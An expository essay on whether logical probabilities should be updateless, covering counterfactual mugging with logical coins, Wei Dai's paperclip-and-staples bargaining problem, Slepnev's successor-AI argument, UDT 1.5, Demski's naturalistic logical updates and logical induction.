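# Should logical probabilities be updateless? Wei Dai's bargaining problem and Vladimir Slepnev's question

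## Updateless decisions and Wei Dai's bargaining problem

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a proposal for how an agent, human or artificial, should choose after learning something. The agent asks which rule it would have chosen before it learned anything, and follows that rule even when the new information makes the rule look foolish. Under most theories of rational choice, the agent instead takes in the new information and then picks whatever looks best. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, proposed UDT in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the discussion of such questions.

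The usual examples involve facts that an agent learns by observation, such as how a coin landed. But an agent with enough time can calculate the millionth digit of pi from pi's definition, and that digit could not have been different. Should an updateless agent set aside what it has calculated, as it sets aside what it has seen? Dai raised the problem in March 2012 with a story about paperclips, and Vladimir Slepnev asked the question in general form a week later.

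### Counterfactual mugging

The thought experiment behind both posts comes from Vladimir Nesov's earlier *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009). Omega, a predictor that neither errs nor lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega works out what the agent would have done after tails, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the money. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. Nesov also rules out two ways the agent could gain by paying after tails. Omega will never come back, so the agent has no reputation to protect, and the coin is deterministic, so no copy of the agent collects the prize in a parallel branch of reality.

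Before the toss the matter looked different. The agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it holds before it learns anything relevant, gave each side of the coin one half. By that prior the agent can compare two policies, a policy being a rule that fixes what it does in each situation it might face. The policy of refusing is worth nothing. The policy of paying when asked is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

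Then the coin lands tails. An ordinary agent updates its prior, assigning tails probability 1. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so it refuses. Only the probabilities in its calculation have changed; its preferences are the same, and nobody has misled it.

An agent of this kind has a reason to change how it makes decisions. If it had heard about the deal before the toss, it would have wanted to commit itself to accepting. Nesov mentions one way to do this, a contract with a third party that costs the agent $1,000 if it later refuses Omega. Decision theorists in this tradition say that such an agent lacks reflective consistency, which means having no wish to replace one's own way of deciding. The contract is a poor remedy because it works only for deals the agent anticipates, and this one arrives after the toss.

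A UDT agent needs no contract to hand over the $100 when Omega asks, because it acts on the policy that is best by its prior. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with the older theories, which select the best action by the agent's present beliefs.

A UDT agent pays someone who tells it a story like Omega's only if its prior favors paying. A commenter called Caspian, writing under Nesov's post, imagined a second predictor that gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse Omega. Suppose the agent will meet this second predictor with probability p and Omega otherwise. The paying policy is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the refusing policy p × $10,000, so paying is better only while p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent with a silly prior will therefore stick to silly policies. This dependence on the prior does little harm with coins, about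 which people agree, but it causes much more trouble with mathematics.

### How the theory handles evidence

Dai's first statement of the theory, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. The agent also has a list of other programs, each a candidate description of the world, with weights that express how much it cares about what happens in each. The agent's own program runs somewhere inside these world programs. The agent looks for the output that would make the world programs run in the way it most prefers. It never updates, which would mean removing the worlds that conflict with its input and rescaling the weights of the rest.

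Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100. If it pays, it ends with $0 on the branch where Omega asks and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 on both. Paying is again better by $4,950 on average, and the agent works this out without forgetting how the coin landed.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them out one by one, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, with a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy is to answer with the share of red balls among those remaining. An agent that follows it changes its answer after every draw exactly as a Bayesian would. The policy can prescribe different actions for different inputs, while the weights the agent uses to judge the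 policy stay fixed.

The 2009 version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses the best output for the input the agent has actually received. In February 2010 Dai replaced it with UDT 1.1, in which, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the agent searches over whole policies and then looks up what the best one prescribes for its own input. The change helps when copies of one agent receive different inputs and have to coordinate. Both versions pay in counterfactual mugging.

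Neither version specified how the agent should treat the results of its own calculations, so the theory had a firm rule for a coin the agent has looked at but not for a digit it has computed. Dai noted in 2009 that the program has to reason about other programs to find out what follows from an output, and that it cannot foresee every result of that reasoning. He called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies the needed probabilities.

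### Uncertainty that calculation could remove

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that calculation or proof could settle. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Most people would assign a probability of about one tenth to each of the ten possible values, and so about one half to the digit being odd. The digit isn't random, since the definition of pi determines it. People are uncertain about it only because nobody can compute it in a reasonable time.

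A probability of one half is reasonable here, but standard probability theory doesn't allow it. The theory requires that a trivially true statement have probability 1 and that logically equivalent statements have the same probability. Suppose an agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and the digit is in fact odd. Then "the digit is odd" follows from the axioms, so given those axioms it is equivalent to a trivial truth such as "0 = 0" and must have probability 1. If the digit is even, the same reasoning gives "the digit is even" probability 1, which leaves 0 for "odd". The theory therefore allows only 0 or 1, and it describes an agent that already knows all the consequences of what it believes.

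This severe standard has a well-known defence. An agent with a credence of one half in a provable statement will sell, for a little over 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The sale loses money in every logically possible world, which looks clearly irrational. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on an idea that Ian Hacking published in 1967 and replies that the worlds that count are those the agent has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. For someone who has not computed the digit, these include worlds in which it is even, although such worlds are impossible. The sale makes money in those worlds, so the agent is ignorant but has made no mistake.

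On Pettigrew's account, learning a digit and seeing a coin both remove worlds from the set the agent still takes seriously. This allows for the 50% credence, but it also raises a problem for UDT. If the two kinds of learning work alike, and an updateless agent sets aside what it learned about the coin when it evaluates policies, there must be some reason why it should not also set aside what it learned about the digit. Later research, including work on the algorithms called logical inductors, has more to offer on the separate question of whether a workable prior over impossible worlds exists.

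### Nesov's logical coin

Nesov had combined the two subjects in September 2009, a few weeks after Dai's first post on UDT. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov keeps the mugging the same but replaces the coin with a logical one, a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, provided the agent would have given up the $100 in the even case.

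An agent that has not computed the digit and gives each parity a probability of one half again expects to gain $4,950 from the policy of paying. At these stakes, paying is the better policy for any agent whose credence in "odd" exceeds 1/101. Once the agent has done the computation, the policy costs $100 and there is no other branch, because the 10,000th digit could not have been 7 in the way that a coin that landed tails could have landed heads.

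Nesov challenged that contrast and recommended treating the two cases alike. His proposal has to explain how Omega, when the digit is odd and the prize is due, determines what the agent would have done had the digit been even. Nesov's answer is that Omega takes the agent's program, finds the step that computes whether the digit is odd, overwrites the result with "false", and runs the rest. People disputed from the start whether this operation has a definite outcome, and Dai was among the doubters.

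Nesov also suggests treating the position of the digit as random, which makes the case easier to picture. Omega might have asked about the 10,000th digit, which is 8, or the 10,001st, which is 5. But if Omega really picks the position at random, some of the positions it could pick do have odd digits, and the uncertainty is again ordinary. The puzzle is hardest when the position is fixed and the alternative is impossible.

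### Paperclips and staples

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) centres on a rival rather than a predictor. The agent wakes up as a paperclip maximizer, which cares only about how many paperclips exist. Omega tells it that, because the millionth digit of pi is odd, Omega has built a universe that could produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and has put the paperclip maximizer in charge. If the digit had been even, the universe could have produced either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and a staples maximizer would have controlled it. The agent checks the digit with its internal calculator and confirms that it is odd.

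Now a staples maximizer arrives and asks for control of the universe. Before you knew the digit, it argues, you would have wanted a deal in which each of us hands control to the other, and you should honour that deal now. (The parities run opposite to Nesov's: here the agent faces the demand when the digit is odd.)

| | Each keeps control | Each hands control to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Digit odd (the actual case) | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |
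| Digit even | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |
| Expected paperclips at even odds | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

The staples maximizer's arithmetic is correct. If neither party knows the digit, the swap multiplies the expected number of paperclips and the expected number of staples each by ten billion, so both parties would agree to it. But if the digit is known to be odd, the swap turns 10¹⁰ certain paperclips into none.

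The deal resembles Nesov's mugging with larger stakes, except that Omega predicts nothing here. The gain in the even case would have come from the staples maximizer's willingness to give up a universe, so the bargain is only worth making with a partner that would have kept its side. Nesov, discussing the problem with Dai in the comments, compared it to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain if both cooperated. He also noticed that learning the digit lowers what each party could expect to get, whichever way the digit turns out, because the party that finds itself in control no longer has a reason to trade. This is odd because in ordinary decision problems free information never makes a lone agent worse off in expectation.

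Dai does not say who is right and raises difficulties for both answers. If the staples maximizer is right, agents should generally act as if they had made the deals they would have made without knowing certain logical facts that they do know, and it is unclear how much they must pretend not to know. Dai asks what deal the agent would have made if it had not known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. A coin toss has a natural reference point, the moment before the toss, but arithmetic has no equivalent. An agent that ignored enough arithmetic could not work out that 5 × 10¹⁹ is more than 5 × 10⁹, which was the only reason for the deal.

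Even if the staples maximizer is wrong, it seems absurd, given the figures, to say that the agent should have refused the swap before it knew the digit. But if the agent was right to agree then and is right to keep control now, its best plan was to make a promise and break it, and a rival that could foresee this would never have agreed.

### Two people and one AI

Dai offers a more practical version. Two people are jointly building an AI and must decide what goals to give it. They don't know many relevant logical facts, such as how powerful the AI will be and how efficiently it will serve each person's aims. They could agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions, which measure numerically how good each outcome is for each person, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know more. Or they could program in both functions separately and let the AI set the weights later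 through a formal bargaining procedure, when it knows more. Dai adds that they could also bargain as if they knew even less than they do, as the staples maximizer's reasoning would suggest.

The first option is close to the paperclip story. An AI that maximizes the plain average of paperclips and staples makes 10²⁰ staples when the digit is odd and 10²⁰ paperclips when it is even, which is exactly the swap. Fixing the weights early means committing to the deal. If the weights are left open, the better-placed party can use what it has since learned, but both parties give up the gain they expected from committing.

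A comment under the post applies the same choice to a single person with conflicting values. The conflicting selves might as well merge into one agent with averaged goals if there is no logical uncertainty, but logical uncertainty may be a reason to keep them separate until more facts are known. Nesov replied that keeping them separate is the safe default anyway, as long as it takes few resources and nobody understands precisely what a merger would lose.

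### Who wrote what

Dai posted the bargaining problem on 21 March 2012. On 28 March Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, posted *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, in which he credits the problem to Dai and recasts it as a counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. In Slepnev's version, the agent has to fix its way of deciding before it can compute the digit, but will be able to compute it by the time Omega asks. Slepnev then argues for paying, using the case of an AI that writes its own successor.

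Later writers have sometimes confused these contributions. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists the bargaining post but not Slepnev's, and *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) correctly names Slepnev as the author of the second. Another 2016 post, *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, credits Dai with using the mugging to illustrate bets on logical coins, although Nesov had published that version in 2009. In 2012, Dai contributed the bargain between two maximizers and asked how much an agent must pretend not to know. Slepnev turned this into a question about the design of UDT, asking whether the theory needs a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements that an agent would keep even after proving some of those statements false.

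## The argument for paying on a logical coin, and the objections

Slepnev first made the case for paying in a chat with Dai, then wrote it up in a comment on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. He repeated it with small changes in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. His argument is as follows.

1. A good decision theory does what it would have precommitted to doing.
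2. Precommitting amounts to a decision problem in which an AI writes its own successor.
3. Suppose the AI must write a program P that will face counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of pi as the coin. The AI cannot compute the digit. P will have all the computing power it needs, and the AI receives whatever P wins or loses.
4. Writing P comes down to supplying one bit: does P pay if asked?
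5. Supplying that bit is equivalent to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. An AI that bets on digits of pi at all will accept this bet, so it writes a P that pays. By premise 1 it should also pay when it faces Omega itself, even if it can compute the digit by then.

If this is right, the agent must permanently keep a logical prior that reflects its early uncertainty about mathematics. Slepnev acknowledged that this is strange. Even if P finds the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, it must pay as though it still cared about worlds where the sum is 5. He conceded that the argument might show only that probabilities are a weird way to represent logical uncertainty.

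He took the puzzle to a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and stated it more sharply in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*. A "stupid" agent that cannot compute the digit should agree to pay, while a "smart" agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But a stupid agent that has to write a smart one will write one that pays, even though the smart agent finds the digit obvious.

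### One bit or two

Nesov objected to premise 4 in the thread under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. The AI cannot compute the digit, but it can refer to the digit, and P will be able to compute it. So the AI could give P a conditional rule, with one action if the digit is odd and another if it is even, just as a policy can depend on observations that nobody has made yet.

A commenter called Tyrrell replied that the conditional rule adds nothing in this puzzle. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so an instruction for the case "asked, and the digit is odd" would never apply, and "pay if asked" is all P needs. Slepnev had first written that Nesov's point defeated his argument, and then added that it didn't. Nesov granted that there was only one bit, but thought it should be set to "don't cooperate".

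The reply works only because the request reveals the digit. If somebody instead offers P a straight bet on the same terms, whatever the digit is, P expects $4,950 from accepting blindly and $5,000 from computing the digit first and accepting only when it will win. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* therefore requires an agent that calculates the digit when it faces a straight bet and still pays in the mugging, so a blanket rule against using computed digits would be too crude.

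### Precommitment and shared knowledge

Nesov's other objection is to premise 1. A promise made in the past can draw only on what the agent knew then. Nesov thought that updateless agents instead do what he called coordination. The agent considers its counterpart in the other branch, works out a joint policy from what they both know, and only then uses the information that it alone has. This doesn't require an earlier time when the agent was ignorant.

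With an ordinary coin, this gives the usual answer. The two counterparts differ only in what they know about how the coin landed, so each sets that information aside and both decide to pay. But a digit of pi is the same for everyone, and both parties can compute it. In Dai's bargain, the paperclip maximizer and the staples maximizer both know that the digit is odd. A joint policy that uses this knowledge gives no weight to the even case, so the staples maximizer has nothing to offer and the paperclip maximizer keeps the universe.

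This depends on a distinction between two kinds of discovery. An agent that sees a coin land tails learns which possible world it is in, and on Nesov's view the heads world still exists and counts for as much as before. An agent that computes a digit and finds it even learns that there is no odd world, so a policy gains nothing from the fact that it would have done well there. One comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* compares this to learning something about one's own values, since it changes the worth of every policy at once. The comment leans towards refusing to pay.

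One commenter in that discussion didn't feel the difference. He or she imagined a safe whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem, and asked why not knowing what is in the safe should be treated differently from not knowing the solution, when the two feel exactly the same. The reply was that a box may be full in some possible worlds and empty in others, whereas every working calculator shows the same digit in every world. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle how an agent should act on it.

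Dai challenged Nesov with a case set before anyone can compute the digit. Omega explains the arrangement and offers the paperclip maximizer the chance to replace itself with an AI that will later hand over control. On the figures given, accepting is the better choice, and Dai asked what decision theory would turn the offer down. UDT1, his original version, would accept the replacement, and UDT2, a later variant, would hand over control without being replaced. Nesov cannot appeal to shared knowledge of the digit here, because nobody has it yet.

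Nesov changed position several times in the thread. He first argued that nothing needed explaining, because information makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, which shrinks the loser's prize, but he later withdrew this argument. He also tried a bargain among four parties, the actual winner and loser and the pair from the impossible case, who would set aside everything the four did not have in common, including the digit. This would restore the swap, but it would require negotiating with agents who know themselves to be impossible. In the end he told Dai that he no longer knew how to make decisions in problems like this one, and Dai replied that he was in a similar state.

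A distinction later drawn by the researcher Abram Demski helps explain why premise 1 is so persuasive in some cases and so doubtful in this one. His *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) separates problems in which the deciding agent itself gains by ignoring information from problems in which only its other possible selves gain. Agent Simulates Predictor is an example of the first type, because an agent that works out what the predictor will do ends up worse off as a result. Counterfactual mugging is of the second type. The agent pays to benefit a possible self that it no longer believes is real, and whether this is an improvement depends entirely on the prior.

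A commenter there replied with essentially Slepnev's argument. An agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility would accept an offer today to become an agent that pays tomorrow, so an AI that can rewrite itself will not keep refusing for long. Demski thought reflective consistency and logical uncertainty might be impossible to combine. He wanted an agent ignorant enough to pay Omega but not too ignorant to make sense of the problem, and he saw no natural line between the two. For example, if the coin is whether some large number is prime, it is unclear how many of the quick primality tests the agent should pretend not to know.

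Premises 2 to 6 are hard to fault as advice to someone writing a successor, but they are much less relevant to an agent that wasn't written by someone ignorant of the digit. A commenter on Slepnev's post makes much the same distinction, saying that a logical prior is very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but that Dai was asking which decision theory he should follow himself, which seems much harder to answer.

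### Is it a fair bet?

Premise 5 treats the digit as equivalent to a coin toss. Whether it is depends on how Omega chose the digit. A commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* said that if Omega picks the position with a quantum coin, the agent should cooperate. If Omega instead searched for a roundish position whose digit had the parity it wanted, the answer depends on Omega's purpose. The discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* gives an extreme case in which Omega searches for complicated statements that are false and promises prizes if they are true. The agent should never pay in that case, even if it is uncertain about every one of the statements.

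One proposed repair has Omega toss a coin to decide whether to ask on even digits or on odd ones. The commenter who suggested it was then willing to pay even when the mathematical fact is as plain as 2 + 2 = 4. But this turns the problem back into ordinary counterfactual mugging, because the chance comes from Omega's coin. A better defence of the premise, also from the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is to suppose that the agent cares about a single world in which Omega's program contains the words "millionth digit". Nobody chose the digit with the agent in mind, so the agent is uncertain only about its parity.

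Someone also argued to Nesov that about half of all logical coins land each way, so an agent that faces many different Omegas does better by always paying. Nesov thought that dividing all possible pies at once was a different problem from dividing a single pie, where an agent does best by keeping the whole pie. He was willing to cooperate only to the extent that one cannot isolate the thought experiment from its other instances.

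### What Omega computes

All of this assumes that Omega can tell, when the digit is odd, what the agent would have done had it been even. Nesov wrote *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* in reply to an argument that an agent can update on its own calculation and win whether the digit is odd or even. Such an agent could be a program that hands over $100 if it computes "odd" and refuses if it computes "even". When the digit is even, the agent keeps its money. When the digit is odd, Omega runs the program, which computes "odd" and hands over $100, so Omega awards the prize. If Omega predicts this way, the agent gains nothing by paying when the digit is even.

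Nesov answers that Omega would be predicting the wrong thing. Omega wants to know what the program would do if the digit, which is actually odd, were even, so it overwrites the expression that tests for oddness before running the program. The edited program refuses, and the agent gets no prize. The edit introduces no contradiction, because Omega replaces the call to the routine for computing pi with a constant and leaves the routine itself unchanged.

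But a program need not contain any such expression. It might be obfuscated machine code, with the test for oddness spread through it. Nesov thought that the meaning of Omega's question determines which part to replace. Dai asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of the digit, and how anyone would compute a case in which 0 is odd. Nesov replied that a distant digit of pi is connected to little else that the agent knows, while the parity of a small number is connected to nearly everything, so the replacement is harder for 0 but no different in kind. Another commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Schoolbook multiplication gives 38, but a machine working in binary has no single step that multiplies 3 by 3, so there is nothing to replace.

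After further thought, Dai concluded that the question has no objective answer. What Omega computes is more or less arbitrary and depends on Omega's program. An agent that knew this program, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself to make Omega's computation come out in its favor. Dai therefore argued that no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent if problems like this count. This is a problem for Slepnev's argument, which faults a refusing agent for being reflectively inconsistent.

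Dai offered an alternative in which Omega asks what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit is even. Omega can get a definite answer by running the agent's program with that message as input. This version is also less puzzling, because the agent has a report that might be false instead of a calculation. But an agent that checks the report will find that it is false whenever the digit is odd. A commenter called jacobt raised this under Slepnev's post in 2012, arguing that if the digit is odd, there is no fact about what you would have done after verifying that it was even, unless your verification had malfunctioned.

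The possibility of a malfunction gives the payer a more ordinary reason to pay. In the 2009 discussion, Dai suggested that an agent whose program Omega may have edited cannot be sure which copy it is. If its calculation comes out "even", the digit may be even, or it may be odd and the agent may be the edited copy that Omega is running to decide about the prize. The agent can't tell, so it pays. This reasoning doesn't require the agent to care about impossible worlds or to doubt that mathematical truths are necessary. But it works only if Omega's edit reaches everything the agent knows about the digit, because a second, independent calculation that Omega had missed would reveal the edit.

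Dai held that his own bargaining problem does not face the difficulty over definition. The staples maximizer has to judge what the paperclip maximizer would have done in the impossible case in order to solve the problem, but one can state the problem without that judgement. The difficulty remains for Slepnev's version. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a later view that it was a mistake to search for one correct procedure for judging what would follow from a false mathematical statement. On this view, many different judgements may be acceptable, and theory should supply only the few constraints that keep them coherent, much as probability theory does for beliefs.

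### The shorter proof

Omega can't use ordinary logic to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even, because a false statement implies everything. If the digit is odd, Omega can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposes that Omega believe whichever statement has the shorter proof. For a program that plainly pays whenever Omega asks, the first statement can be proved in a few lines, while the second requires a proof that the digit is odd, which means computing a million digits of pi.

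*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* applies the same idea to an agent's own actions. A "natural" proof works out the consequences of an action directly. A "spurious" proof first simulates the whole agent to show that it won't take the action, from which any claim about the action's consequences follows. Natural proofs tend to be shorter because they skip the simulation.

Someone objected that the rule seems to punish agents for an accident of mathematics. If there happened to be a very short proof of the digit's parity, an agent might have no way to make the proof of its own good behaviour shorter. The reply was that such an easily proved fact works poorly as a coin, because an agent would have worked it out beforehand and never committed to paying. This partly answers Dai's question about how much arithmetic an agent must pretend not to know. The answer depends on how hard the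 fact was to work out for whoever made the commitment, even if it has since become obvious.

### Slepnev's model with three lengths of proof

In 2018, in the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev turned the rule into a small formal model. The agent can search only short proofs. The predictor can search medium proofs, long enough to simulate the agent completely. Proving whether the digit is even or odd takes a long proof. If the digit is odd, the predictor awards the $10,000 when it finds a medium proof that "the digit is even" implies "the agent pays". The agent looks for short proofs of what each action would yield in the even case and in the odd case, adds the two amounts, and takes the action with the higher total.

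| | Digit even | Digit odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| Refuse | $0 | $10,000 if the predictor finds its proof, otherwise $0 | $10,000 or $0 |

A short proof establishes how much the agent gets by paying, since it is easy to show that the predictor can simulate the agent. Suppose the agent refuses. It would do so only if it had found a proof that refusing yields $10,000, which requires the predictor to have a medium proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. But the predictor can also simulate the agent to get a medium proof that it refuses. Together, the two proofs show that the digit is not even. This contradicts the assumption that no medium proof can settle the digit, so the agent pays.

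Slepnev saw a serious flaw in this result. The agent doesn't know, as we do, that the digit is hard, so it cannot rule out a medium proof that the digit is odd. If such a proof existed, "the digit is even" would imply anything, the predictor would find its proof for every agent, and refusers would collect the prize too. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no medium proof can derive a contradiction in its mathematics, because a contradiction would prove everything, including that the digit is odd. Short proofs cannot do that. So the agent pays only because it cannot work out what would happen if it refused. Slepnev thought the main trouble with logical coins in general was that an agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard.

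Demski questioned whether the agent needs a proof. It could guess that the digit is hard to compute, from experience or from the kind of assumption that cryptographers rely on. A logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them with more computation, might learn to make such guesses. If the agent has no grounds for the guess, it is right to take seriously the possibility that the predictor will work out the digit.

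The guess doesn't have to be confident. Let q be the chance that, if the digit is odd, the predictor can prove it and so rewards everybody. At even odds on the digit, refusing is worth $5,000 × q and paying is still worth $4,950, so paying is better if q is below 0.99.

Slepnev conceded that Demski might be right, in which case the design could be simple. The agent would run a logical inductor for a small fixed time, pick the successor program that looks best by the inductor's probabilities, and hand control to it. The successor would compute the digit when offered a straight bet and pay in a mugging. Demski worried about the fixed time because a logical inductor's early probabilities can be very bad, and an agent that chooses by them may commit itself to a terrible policy.

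## Attempts to build a prior over logical facts

Five years of more elaborate proposals preceded Slepnev's 2018 design, in which an inductor runs briefly and then picks a successor. Those earlier proposals were meant to pass the test from *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which requires the agent to pay in the mugging but to compute the digit before answering an ordinary bet.

To pass, the agent needs a logical prior that gives some weight to the false answer as well as the true one. It can't give every statement a probability of one half. Demski pointed out in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* that a prior over impossible worlds needs enough structure to give reasonable results. An agent that gave even odds to "whoever pays Omega loses $100" could not compare policies.

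### Two failures at the 2013 workshop

Slepnev worked on the problem with Paul Christiano at the MIRI workshop in September 2013. They started from a method that Christiano and Benja Fallenstein had found for spreading probability over consistent theories. The method begins with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms. If the theory already proves or refutes an axiom, the method leaves the theory unchanged. Otherwise, it randomly adds either the axiom or its negation.

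A consistent theory that contains arithmetic gets every digit of pi right, so it can't be used for the mugging. The workshop therefore relaxed the requirement to "local consistency", meaning that the theory has no *short* proof of a contradiction. But then the method can get stuck, because adding an axiom and adding its negation may each create a short contradiction. Going back to adjust the earlier probabilities might make them oscillate forever.

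The second attempt gave each complete theory a quality between 0 and 1, the chance that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. A statement's quality was that of the best theory containing it. "If A, then B" counted as true, even for a false A, when "A and B" had the same quality as A alone. This definition fails for the claim that PA, the standard axioms of arithmetic, never leads to a contradiction. PA can neither prove nor refute this claim, so some fully consistent theories contain PA and the claim, while others contain PA and its negation, and both combinations have quality 1. The definition then makes PA imply both the claim and its negation. Omega needs a definite answer about what the agent would have done, which a rule like this cannot guarantee.

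### UDT 1.5

According to Slepnev, the third attempt succeeded. It uses the earlier observation that natural proofs about an action's consequences tend to be shorter than spurious ones.

1. Choose some theories and give them weights. For the mugging, these could be arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and arithmetic plus "the digit is odd", with a weight of one half each. One of the two is inconsistent, but the agent doesn't need to know which.
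2. In each theory, generate proofs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and throw out the invalid ones. Keep the proofs that start from "the agent does this" and end with a statement of what it receives. The probability of a given payoff is the share of these proofs that end with it.
3. Use the probabilities to compare programs the agent could run, instead of actions it could take. Run the best program and do what it returns.

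In the inconsistent theory every statement has a proof, including absurd statements about payoffs. But a proof that exploits the contradiction has to include the computation of the digit, which makes it very long. If each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of being drawn, a proof 20 symbols longer than another is about a millionth as likely to be drawn. The direct derivation therefore dominates even though the theory is inconsistent.

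The third step is included because, in the ordinary bet, an agent that compared only the actions "accept" and "refuse" would accept without computing the digit. Slepnev borrowed the idea of choosing the next program to run from Dai's UDT2. Two of the available programs compare as follows.

| Program | Ordinary bet | Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes without computing | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Compute the digit and say yes only if it is odd | $5,000 | $0 |

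The agent can fill in the second row without knowing the digit, because a short proof from the program's text shows that the program answers yes exactly when the digit is odd. On the ordinary bet, the program wins $10,000 in the "odd" theory, and in the "even" theory it declines and loses nothing. After choosing this program, the agent runs it and finds the real digit. In the mugging, the same program earns nothing in either theory, because it doesn't pay if the digit is even and Omega therefore withholds the prize if the digit is odd.

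UDT 1.5 passes both parts of the test, but only "given a suitable prior", as Slepnev put it. The workshop had no rule for choosing the theories or their weights, so somebody has to decide in advance that the theories should disagree about this digit. Slepnev numbered it 1.5 because he didn't want to use a whole version number on something that might turn out to be wrong.

### Demski's naturalistic update

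*Naturalistic Logical Updates* replaces the workshop's prior with one that also treats proving a theorem as ordinary evidence, as Demski wanted. An updateless agent could keep such a prior forever and still behave like an updating agent wherever impossible worlds don't affect the outcome, as in the ordinary bet.

The evidence consists of constraints. A constraint is a finite set of sentences of which exactly one is true, such as the ten sentences that each give a possible value of a digit. Probabilities respect a constraint if they add up to 1 over its sentences. Demski's prior has a "naturalistic logical update" if, for every constraint, conditioning on the statement that the constraint is *provable* gives probabilities that respect it.

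A commenter found it suspicious to condition on provability rather than truth. Demski replied that a theorem prover shows that a statement is provable, whether the prover runs inside the agent or on somebody else's computer, and that the agent should treat both reports alike. An agent that took its own theorems as true, but other provers' theorems only as provable, would respond differently to the same information. Christiano had called a puzzle of this kind the "paradox of ignorance". Demski also argued that an updateless agent would not endorse a built-in rule to update on truth. Under its prior, its future self might prove false statements, so it would rewrite itself to remove the rule.

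Demski proved that a computable prior with this property exists. His construction draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept, according to a provability logic called GLS. A sentence's probability is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. A computer can always determine whether sentences are consistent in GLS, so it can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy. In GLS, whatever is provable is true, so a sampled collection that contains "this constraint is provable" must also obey the constraint, which gives the required update. A weaker provability logic would allow a constraint to be provable but false, so learning of a proof would change little.

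Demski did not prove that the probabilities approach a coherent set of beliefs as the agent learns more theorems. He also did not prove the property he had wanted most, that the updateless agent acts like an updating one when impossible worlds are irrelevant. The construction does not cover failed searches, although a long, fruitless search for a proof should make a statement less credible. He thought an extension could probably handle this.

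Updating on proofs in this Bayesian way may have a deeper problem. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, Demski warned that someone choosing which theorems the agent sees can manipulate its probabilities. He suspected, but had not proved in general, that the probabilities would never settle. The agent would see no danger, because every computable prior gives the fully consistent possibilities a total probability of zero. Under such a prior, a manipulator could keep finding the right proofs only by extraordinary luck.

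### Logical induction

The best-developed theory of probabilities for mathematical statements does not use Bayesian updating on proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market in which every statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the statement's probability. A separate process publishes theorems day after day, and traders buy and sell based on prices so far.

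A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every outcome that the published theorems leave open. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it, where "efficient" means that the trader's computing time is polynomial in the number of days. If the market keeps pricing a statement and its negation at 40 cents each, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of receiving $1 without knowing what the statement means, so a logical inductor has to stop making such mistakes.

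The same pressure gives sensible odds on digits of pi. If no efficient method predicts a sequence of distant digits, the market comes to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents and "this digit is even" at about 50 cents, long before it can compute the digits. Otherwise a trader could profit on average by betting on many of them.

A comment under Yuan's post explains that the algorithm finds its prices by combining all the efficient traders into one large trader and looking for prices at which that trader would neither buy nor sell. Such prices always exist because the rules require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader may not switch abruptly from buying to selling at 60 cents.

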